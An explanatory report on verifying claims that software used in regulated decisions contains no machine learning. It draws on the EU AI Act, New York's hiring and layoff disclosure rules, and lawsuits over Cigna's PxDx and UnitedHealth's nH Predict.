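# Verifying that software used in regulated decisions contains no machine learning

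## What it means to say that software contains no machine learning

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a training procedure works out part of the program from data. In ordinary programming a person writes each rule, whereas in machine learning a person picks a general form and supplies past cases, and the procedure finds the numbers that fit them. Those numbers, called learned parameters, can be the few dozen points on a credit scorecard or the billions of weights in a neural network. An absence claim is a statement that a product or decision process contains no machine learning. Absence claims matter because some laws and contracts impose duties on AI that don't apply to other software, and because the claim often comes from a vendor who keeps the source code secret.

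In a hypothetical example, a city benefits office buys a system for deciding housing allowances, under a contract in which the vendor states, "This product contains no AI." When an applicant fills in a form, the software looks up the household's income in a tax database, fetches a fraud-risk score from an outside firm, applies the eligibility rules, and puts the file in a caseworker's queue with a suggested answer. The caseworker signs, and a letter goes out. The decision pipeline is everything between the form and the letter, including the people.

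In the EU, that distinction can determine which legal duties apply. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, lists judging who is eligible for essential public benefits as a "high-risk" use. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include a system that only recommends an answer on unemployment benefit to a case handler. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed start date for the duties on such systems. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) puts the fines at up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover. Some automated decision-making does not count as an AI system, and if the vendor's product is of that kind, the duties do not apply to it.

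### Absent, switched off, or without effect

The vendor's line could mean three quite different things, and the office would need different evidence for each.

It could mean that no learned component is in the product at all. A single model file in the installation folder would refute this. Confirming it takes much more: a complete account of what ships and of every outside service the product calls, and then the origin of each table of numbers in the code. A search that turns up nothing supports the claim only as far as the search reached, and only for the version the auditor had. (Next month's update is a new product, for this purpose.)

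The claim that software contains no machine learning could mean that a model is present but switched off. For example, a vendor may sell the same package to other cities with a fraud-prediction module that this office never licensed. The auditor then needs the settings, a list of the people who could change them, and logs for the whole period in which the office was making decisions, because a screenshot of the disabled setting covers only one moment. In its draft high-risk guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a system can be high-risk without being in use, because the test is what the provider intends it for when it goes on the market. A vendor who ships an eligibility-scoring model switched off may therefore still have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

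A vendor may instead say that the software runs a model but that the model makes no difference to the decision. This is a causal claim, so the evidence has to compare each decision with the one that would have been made without the model. If the software decides alone, an auditor can blank the model's output and rerun old cases. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen cases changes, the true rate of changes is below roughly 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That is good evidence for the vendor's claim, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a caseworker decides, rerunning the software is not enough, because it can't show what the caseworker would have decided without seeing the score. A model can also influence decisions by affecting which cases people investigate. The European Commission includes a system that only flags applications for human investigation among its high-risk examples,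 because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay and sometimes refusal.

The Act has an exemption based on much the same idea. A system for a listed use is exempt from the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and so does not materially influence the outcome. Under the European Commission's draft, converting scanned files to text and sorting them into fixed folders can qualify. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, and neither does making a recommendation on the specific case. Adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself, and a system that profiles people can never qualify. The provider makes this assessment of its own product, and market authorities supervise only later, so the benefits office is again relying on a vendor's statement.

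If the three claims are about the same piece of software, each implies the next. If the product contains no model, none is running, and if none is running, none affects the decision. The reverse does not hold. An auditor's finding that the model never changed an answer does not show that the product contains no model, since the vendor has already admitted that it contains one. A vendor could easily prove that the model has no effect and then advertise the product as containing no AI.

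### Where the law draws the line

Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Ordinary software can meet most of the definition's seven elements. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) treats inference as the element that separates AI from other software. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "infers how" refers to the building phase, when the developer uses techniques that derive a model from data or work from encoded human knowledge. A system does not have to keep learning once it is in use.

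The mention of encoded knowledge makes the legal term "AI" broader than machine learning. The Commission's examples of AI include an early medical expert system, which used an engine to chain together doctors' rules and was never trained. A benefits product built the same way could legally be AI but contain no machine learning. It is not clear how this fits with the exclusion for human-made rules.

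The legal term is also narrower than machine learning, because the European Commission leaves out several kinds of simple method:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules;
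- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Of simple prediction the Commission concedes that it may technically count as machine learning, and excludes it anyway "due to its performance".

Most of the argument is about paragraph 42 of the guidelines, on optimisation, which mentions linear and logistic regression. These are standard methods in credit scoring that fit a weighted sum of the inputs to past outcomes. The paragraph could be read as putting regression outside the Act, or as excluding only tools that make regression run faster. Its reasoning also conflicts with Recital 12. It says these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'", whereas according to the recital the capacity to infer is what transcends it. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties,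 makes this objection and argues that logistic regression is inside the Act when an office uses it to judge eligibility for benefits. That seems the better reading of the Act itself, but ECB Banking Supervision noted in November 2025 that there was "no clarity yet" on the point.

In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB, which supervises banks, asked for linear and logistic regression to be expressly excluded from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring, arguing that a small and stable set of parameters fully explains how they work. That transparency might justify regulating regression lightly, but the parameters are still learned.

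Poretschkin offers a more orderly way to think about the boundary, which grades systems by how much the data settle:

| Level | What the data settle | Example | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several listed alternatives to use | Automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
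| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees, nearest neighbours | Yes |
| 4 | The features the rule works on | Deep neural networks | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), a Bulgarian case that reached the court in January 2026 concerns whether the term "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert entered.

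### Three borderline items

Suppose the benefits system has a hand-written rule: refuse if monthly household income is above €1,800. If the figure comes from the housing regulation, the rule is level 0 and about as far from machine learning as software gets. But if an analyst ran a decision-tree algorithm over ten years of old files, found that €1,800 best separated the grants from the refusals, and typed it in, the number is a learned parameter, even though the code is identical. Poretschkin's treatment of human editing is consistent with this. If an expert merges two of the algorithm's income bands, the structure still comes from data, but it no longer does if the expert discards the bands and sets new ones.

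A frozen scorecard is harder. Say the office ranks urgent applications with a table of points that a consultant fitted to case files in 2014, and nobody has touched the points since. Poretschkin made two cards of this general sort for credit, from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, and the construction shows where the learning sits. The builder cuts each variable into bins and computes a "weight of evidence" for each bin $B$:

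$$\mathrm{WoE}(B) = \ln p_0(B) - \ln p_1(B)$$

Here $p_0(B)$ is the share of all good payers who fall in the bin and $p_1(B)$ the share of all defaulters. Logistic regression then finds a weight $w$ for each variable, and a scaling step turns the result into points. With 20 points for each doubling of the odds of repayment, a bin is worth

$$\frac{20}{\ln 2}\, w \,\mathrm{WoE}(B) \approx 28.9\, w \,\mathrm{WoE}(B)$$

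One past payment that was 30 to 59 days late has a WoE of −0.882 and lowers the score by 13 points on one of the cards, which implies a $w$ of about 0.51. The −13 is the rescaled product of two estimates from data, the WoE and $w$, although it looks like a number a banker might have chosen by judgment.

For one card a decision-tree algorithm chose the bins and an automatic procedure chose the variables. For the other a human did both, and left only the regression to the computer. On AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks people (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), the cards got 0.8517 and 0.8502. For zero, one, and two or more late payments, the points were 8, −13 and −28 on one and 8, −14 and −29 on the other. Yet the tree-built card is at level 3 and the hand-built card at level 1, so one is an AI system under the Act and the other may not be. The late-payment points give no clue which is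 which. (The income bins do: the tree cut at 3,332.5 and 4,621.5, the human at 3,000 and 5,000. A little rounding would hide that.)

Freezing the parameters does not change this, since the Act does not require a system to adapt after deployment. Both cards would still contain learned parameters if a clerk added up the points on paper.

A rule written by a programmer may also use a score from another company, for example by holding an application if an outside firm's fraud score is above 700. The vendor's product itself contains no model, so a contract clause saying that it contains no machine learning may be literally true. But the decision pipeline still includes a model, which runs on the other company's server. The European Commission similarly considers a credit scoring system high-risk even when one company produces the score and another uses it to decide on a loan or a tenancy. The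 draft guidelines also treat split architectures as a whole, to stop providers from designing around the rules.

For a claim about the decision, which is what the applicant cares about, the boundary therefore has to include every input that a model produced. If a trained text-recognition tool read the income figure off a scanned payslip, for example, the pipeline contains machine learning, even though the Act would probably exempt the tool as a narrow procedural aid.

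Code written by an AI tool does not necessarily contain machine learning. Suppose the vendor's programmer asked a language model to turn the housing regulation into a function, checked the result and shipped it. The shipped function is a fixed set of rules that anyone can compare with the regulation line by line, and it runs without the language model. The vendor can truthfully say that no model runs in the pipeline, but not that it made the product without AI. The Commission's guidelines on the definition do not address this case, and a lawyer could argue from the word "solely" in Recital 12 that the definition covers such code. An auditor should still ask about any number in the code that is not in the regulation.

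### Where a rule came from

Whether a rule was learned depends on how it was produced. The two €1,800 rules are identical on disk and behave identically on every applicant, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the program or testing its outputs. Records of where each figure came from could distinguish them, such as the script that ran the fit, the data it used, or the minutes of the meeting where somebody chose the figure.

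This problem mostly goes away at the top of Poretschkin's scale. Nobody writes a hundred million decimal weights by hand, so the size and shape of a neural network's file show that its weights were learned. The origin of small items such as thresholds, points and coefficients is harder to determine, because a person could have made them up. Simple methods that use such values are common in credit scoring.

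An auditor has roughly six kinds of evidence to work with:

- Statements, in which a vendor or user declares the absence, usually with legal liability if the declaration is false.
- Component lists, which are inventories of the parts of a product, and only as complete as their compilers made them.
- Settings and logs, which can show what was running, when, and who could change it.
- Code, where a reader can look for calls to models and for numbers without an explanation.
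- Behaviour, meaning the outputs for chosen inputs, which is better at exposing influence than origin.
- Recomputed results, where past decisions go through a known set of rules again and any mismatch needs explaining.

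## New York: employers who declare that they use no AI

The easiest evidence to obtain for a claim that no AI was used is the word of whoever made the decision, and both New York City and New York State have relied on it. Under a city law on hiring software, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those that decide it does not need not report anything. The state asks employers planning a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. Few employers have declared themselves covered by the city law, and no published count of the state layoff notices includes an employer that reported automation.

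### Who falls outside the hiring law

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to "automated employment decision tools", since July 2023. An employer that uses one to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell the candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

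Part of the definition is technical, and that part is broad. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it takes in any computational process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". A frozen scorecard would probably count. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and under the city's rules it does so only if the employer

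- relies on the tool's output alone,
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that other factors, including human judgment, had pointed to.

Suppose an employer gives a résumé-scoring model 30% of the weight in its hiring decision, an interview 35% and a work sample 35%. The law does not cover the model, provided nobody uses it to overrule the other criteria. Another employer that gives the same model 40%, and the interview and work sample 30% each, needs an audit. Yet the first employer's model can still determine who gets the job when candidates are close. When that employer truthfully states that the law does not apply, it is claiming only that something else counts for more than the model, not that the model is absent, switched off or without effect.

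An outsider can't check that from the software, because the two employers run identical copies. The evidence is in how each one makes decisions, and a recruiter who glances at a score while reading a résumé may not give it a specific weight that could be recorded. The technical part is also difficult for the employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that most employers lease these tools from vendors, whom the law does not bind, and that typically neither the employer nor its auditor can see the vendor's training data or inner workings.

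### A search of 391 employers

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen applicant might. The students found bias audits for 18 employers (5%), notices to candidates for 13 (3%), and both for 11. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

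It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The study rejects that inference and lists seven things that a missing audit or notice could mean:

- The employer has no such tool.
- It has one but has never heard of the law.
- It has one and has decided that the law does not cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
- It has had the audit done and is keeping the results back.
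- It sends the notice by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only in the first case would it be true that the employer uses no AI. In the study, "null compliance" means that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complying with the law or violating it. A researcher can count the employers that comply openly but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

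The search also had limits. The sample overrepresented employers that hire Cornell graduates, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies. A follow-up by email found two audits the students had missed.

Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some of those may have had no tool, while others may have had one that they considered too minor to count, and their answer does not show which. Another employer said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs, which is a claim that the software is switched off for those jobs. On several websites the students found the opposite of the required notice, a statement that the company did not use automated tools in hiring or did not rely solely on them. Not relying solely on a tool is no defence, since the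 law can cover a tool that is not the only factor in a decision.

Many of these employers were probably right that the law did not cover their software. For instance, vendors sell AI that schedules interviews, and scheduling need not affect who advances. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some New York employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that dropped its tool because of the law from one that kept the tool and ignored the law.

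Employers that published no audit may have worse results than those that did. The audits report impact ratios, which compare the rate at which a tool favours one group with the rate for the most favoured group. By convention in US discrimination law, a ratio under 0.8 invites scrutiny. Nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is consistent with employers publishing good results and withholding bad ones, although Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove it.

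A company lawyer might well advise saying nothing. At $1,500 a day, a year of violation costs $547,500 in theory, though the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. A discrimination suit can cost much more, and the plaintiff could use a published audit as evidence.

### What the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

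That gap shows how poorly the city was reading the audits, but we can learn little from it about employers' claims that they use no AI. All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting, and several could belong to one company. Employers that had published nothing were not in the sample.

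The city relied on complaints to catch violations by employers who said they used no AI. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Better call handling would only partly solve the problem, because applicants rarely complain about a model they don't know exists. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but because it relied on complaints, it would have seen none even if non-compliance were widespread.

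The sources disagree about whether the city could have looked harder. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely uses it. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documents, which could test a claim that a tool is out of scope. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, so an employer that keeps quiet and attracts no complaint has little reason to expect these checks.

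### The question on layoff notices

The state's question is more direct. New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) system applies to businesses with 50 or more employees. Bloomberg Government's *Businesses Would Report AI Layoffs to New York Under Hochul Plan* explains that they must give the state at least 90 days' notice before they close a site, relocate or carry out a mass layoff, and that the information then becomes public. In March 2025, on Governor Kathy Hochul's instructions, the state's Department of Labor added a question on whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box for yes must then name the technology.

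GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that by February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None gave AI as a reason. The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that all three had discussed adopting AI tools. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May that there were still no notices citing AI. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reported the same in December, but its wording covers only "the year since" the change and may be based on the spring figures.

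Employers nationally have been more willing to attribute job cuts to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, whose figures Giella reports, counted 54,694 such US job cuts by this point in 2025 and 142,393 so far in 2026, or 21% of all cuts this year. The comparison with New York is loose, since the periods only partly overlap and the totals are national. Companies may also exaggerate AI's role in public, because investors tend to prefer it to falling sales as an explanation for job cuts.

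An honest employer might have good reasons to leave the box empty. Filers gave ordinary causes such as the economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy or a relocation, and a bank that is trying out chatbots may close a branch for unrelated reasons. It is also unclear what "automation" covers, and whether AI must be the sole cause or just one of several. National Law Review notes that the legislature never amended the WARN statute to include the question, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. An empty box could therefore mean that the employer considered the question and meant no, read it narrowly, or skipped it.

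Still, it is surprising that no employer ticked the box in more than 750 notices. The wording is broad enough to cover ordinary automation such as warehouse robots and self-checkout machines, which have been replacing workers for years.

### How much an unchecked no is worth

Let $p$ be the share of filing employers for whom automation really did contribute, and $r$ the chance that such an employer ticks the box. If the employers answer independently, and nobody ticks the box by mistake, the chance that all 162 leave it empty is

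$$(1 - pr)^{162}$$

This drops below 5% once $pr$ exceeds about 1.8%. The empty boxes are decent evidence that $pr$ is small, but they don't show how large $p$ and $r$ are individually. Automation may have contributed for 1% of employers, all of whom would admit it, or for 30%, of whom only 6% would. Another year of zeros would roughly halve the limit on $pr$ but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

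The value of a single employer's "no" also depends on $r$. Suppose an official thinks, before opening the file, that there is a 30% chance that automation played a part. An empty box lowers that to about 4% if $r$ is 90%, but only to about 29% if $r$ is 6%.

Little about the layoff notices pushes $r$ up. A yes is public and may upset staff and unions. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the question was on the form. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) cites $500 a day and back pay for failing to file a notice, which is a different offence from answering the AI question wrongly. Published accounts describe no penalty against any employer over its answer, and they don't make clear whether the Department of Labor checks the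 answers. A false answer would be riskier on a certificate that carries liability for fraud, like those US federal contractors sign.

The laws that followed mostly require more disclosure. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, requires employers to say when AI caused a mass layoff, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged. Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October 2026. In New York, The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to act on it in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

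A separate New York proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would give employers stronger reasons both to answer truthfully and to answer falsely. They would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the AI vendor, which would give an inspector something to check. Wilful violations could bring penalties of up to $10,000 a day. But an employer that admitted to a displacement would also owe the affected workers a 90-day transition, with continued work or pay, or retraining. This would make admitting a displacement much more expensive, so the penalty would deter false answers only if employers thought there was a real chance of getting caught.

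Random checks would create that chance, and the state would not need many. Suppose it picked 60 employers at random from those that had left the box empty, and asked each for its recent software contracts and the internal papers behind the layoffs. If inspectors could reliably recognise a false answer and found none, the state could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of those that left the box empty had answered falsely. Sixty is a little over a third of the employers that filed in the first year.

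## Health insurers: disputes over whether an algorithm decided

In two US lawsuits, patients say that health insurers let software deny their claims after promising that doctors would decide. Cigna says its tool, PxDx, contains no AI. UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, makes predictions from past cases, but the company says the tool plays no part in denials. Unlike the New York agencies that relied on employers' statements, the patients can ask a court to order a company to hand over its internal documents.

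### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

When a doctor bills Cigna for one of about 50 cheap tests and procedures, the bill includes a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks whether Cigna's list accepts that diagnosis for that procedure. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a doctor on Cigna's staff, called a medical director, who can sign the denial. The signature matters because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

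In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 denials took ten seconds.

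An average of 1.2 seconds per claim leaves room for only a few careful reviews. If the doctors had spent two minutes on 1% of the claims, that would account for the whole average and leave no time for the other 99%. So the figure, if it is right, is strong evidence that nobody reviewed most of these claims individually. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. That list does not include the patient's medical records, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw them. The two sides may mostly disagree about how long the doctors looked at a few lines of data.

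A doctor can sign a denial in a second whether it came from a neural network or from a list that a committee wrote, so the speed of signing doesn't show whether the software uses machine learning.

Cigna's PxDx software probably contains no machine learning, but it is an algorithm. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)", and it said on a separate fact page that the software doesn't use machine learning either. But a program that compares two codes and sorts claims by the result is an algorithm in any ordinary sense. The best evidence that PxDx wasn't trained comes from ProPublica's critical investigation of the company. According to ProPublica, a former pediatrician named Alan Muney and his team at Cigna drew up a list of tests approved for certain illnesses, and the system turned down claims that didn't match. An auditor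 could check this fairly easily by comparing the software's list with Cigna's published coverage policies. For example, the company says that more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and any code that is in the policy but missing from the list would need an explanation.

Whether the list influenced decisions is a separate question, and an internal presentation gives more direct evidence on it than the review times do. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, and they added it. The estimate compares outcomes with and without the tool, but it is only a forecast. Cigna could fairly reply that its coverage policy caused the denials and that the software only made the policy cheap to enforce.

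The main lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. Three of the patients dropped out of the case then. Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) had argued that PxDx never denied the claims of two of them, and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted this argument for all three after a Cigna doctor gave an affidavit. The doctor's sworn statement that PxDx was not involved was therefore enough to end their part of the case.

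Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the schedule the parties proposed in that August filing, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover all affected members.

### nH Predict and the timing of reviews

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the US public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages what happens after a hospital stay, including how long the plan pays for a skilled nursing facility. The nH Predict model estimates how long a patient will stay there, how much function they will regain and where they will go next. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says the model's data come only from past stays in such facilities.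 The model therefore almost certainly contains learned parameters, and the dispute is about whether they affected anyone's coverage.

The patients allege that nH Predict replaced doctors, although their policy documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports that they also allege the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate". An error rate that high would be a serious failing if people followed the model, but it isn't evidence that they did.

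UnitedHealth answers that only doctors can deny coverage. It has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve a stay or refer it to one of about 122 medical directors. The directors decide the referred cases without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for instance by ordering safety equipment for the home, and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility.

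Those dates could strongly affect when coverage ends. Suppose the tool predicts a 16-day stay, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. A doctor who has never seen the prediction finds that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care, and coverage ends. If the tool had predicted 22 days, the review might have come on day 21, and the patient might have had six more days of coverage. UnitedHealth's statement about its doctors can therefore be true even if the model shortened the stay. The company says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule, so it would be useful to measure how far they depart from the tool's dates.

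### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the court refused because the facts and the law were too "enmeshed". In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* set out what the company must produce, including some documents going back to 2017.

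| Material | Must UnitedHealth produce it? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Yes | What staff thought the tool was for |
| Design goals, and the names of the developers | Yes | Whether the company built it to replace doctors' judgment |
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims | Yes | Whether practice changed when the tool arrived |
| Savings expected from buying naviHealth | Yes | Whether the company was counting on shorter stays |
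| Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors | Yes | Whether staff had to follow the predictions |
| Records of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict | Yes | What its own overseers found |
| Names of staff who decided in 300 members' cases | Yes | Who can testify about what they saw |
| The tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines | No | How the model produces a prediction |
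| Policies at rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals | No | What happened where the tool was not in use |

The court left out the source code because it was not persuaded that the code was relevant to a breach of contract. That is reasonable if the only question is who made the decision, since the code can't show whether a nurse deferred to its output.

The last row also rests on a claim of absence: UnitedHealth filed a sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict at those hospitals. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, and the judge wrote that the record "demonstrates" the tool isn't used there. The claim is plausible, given where the model's data come from. But because the patients lacked contrary evidence, they could not get the documents that might have provided it. An auditor with a right of inspection could examine those documents without having such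 evidence first.

Document production has been slow. Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the company got an extra month beyond the original deadline of 30 March. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then allowed more time. On 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts. The defence concerns premiums, and one measure of damages in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is the amount that members overpaid for plans that did not deliver the promised review.

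### Evidence that a tool influenced people

An auditor can start with the override rate, the share of cases in which staff depart from what the software indicates. If Cigna's doctors almost never paid a claim that PxDx had flagged, they may have been accepting the flags without review, or the flags may have been right. To find out which, the auditor can give other doctors a random sample of the same claims, mixed with unflagged ones and with the flags removed. If those doctors would pay 80 of 1,000 flagged claims and Cigna's doctors paid one, the flag probably changed about 79 decisions.

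Appeals are a poor substitute. ProPublica describes a patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

For nH Predict, the auditor would compare the day coverage ended with the day the model predicted. Close agreement doesn't prove influence, because an accurate model could match the decisions even if staff ignored it. A better test is to run the model on stays from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth's plans started using it, and measure how closely it matches decisions it couldn't have affected. If the match became much closer once staff could see the predictions, they were probably following them. To run this test, the patients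 would need a working copy of the model, and the court has not ordered the company to provide its code or data.

Staff targets can be more direct evidence. An instruction to keep stays close to the predicted length would nearly prove what the company wanted, though the auditor would still have to check that staff complied. A target for speed shows only pressure to work fast. For instance, Cigna's medical directors got monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, but the company says they have no incentive to deny claims.

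Logs of what each reviewer opened, and when, would show whether a Cigna doctor opened the coverage policy before signing, or whether a UnitedHealth doctor opened the nH Predict report. Even if no doctor opened a report, the auditor would still have to check the coordinators' referral notes and review dates, because a prediction can affect the decision through those.

Another kind of evidence is the change in outcomes after an insurer adopts a tool. The Minnesota court cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict tool. But UnitedHealth began using both in July 2019, and the new contractor's staff, training or habits could have raised denials without a model.

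Hospitals where naviHealth worked without the model could help to separate the two. Let $N$ be the denial rate for requests to enter a nursing facility and $R$ the rate for requests to enter a rehabilitation hospital. A rough estimate of the model's effect is

$$(N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})$$

If $N$ rose from 10% to 22% and $R$ from 10% to 20%, only about 2 of the 12 points could be attributed to the model. This estimate assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is debatable because the patients differ. Still, the rehabilitation hospitals are a useful comparison because the tool was not in use there, which is the same reason the court excluded their policies as irrelevant. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of these advance requests in May 2023, which provides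 a second date to test. A sudden fall in denials then would suggest that the model had contributed to them.

### The laws in California and Texas

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, AI tools may not refuse, postpone or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity, even if those grounds are only part of the reason, and may not take the place of a provider's decision (Proskauer, 2024). Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the law covers algorithms as well as AI and requires audits and compliance reviews. An insurer therefore gains little by showing that its software was never trained. Cigna might instead rely on its argument that PxDx refuses payment after treatment and so never denies care, but Fenwick thinks the law appears to cover retrospective reviews too.

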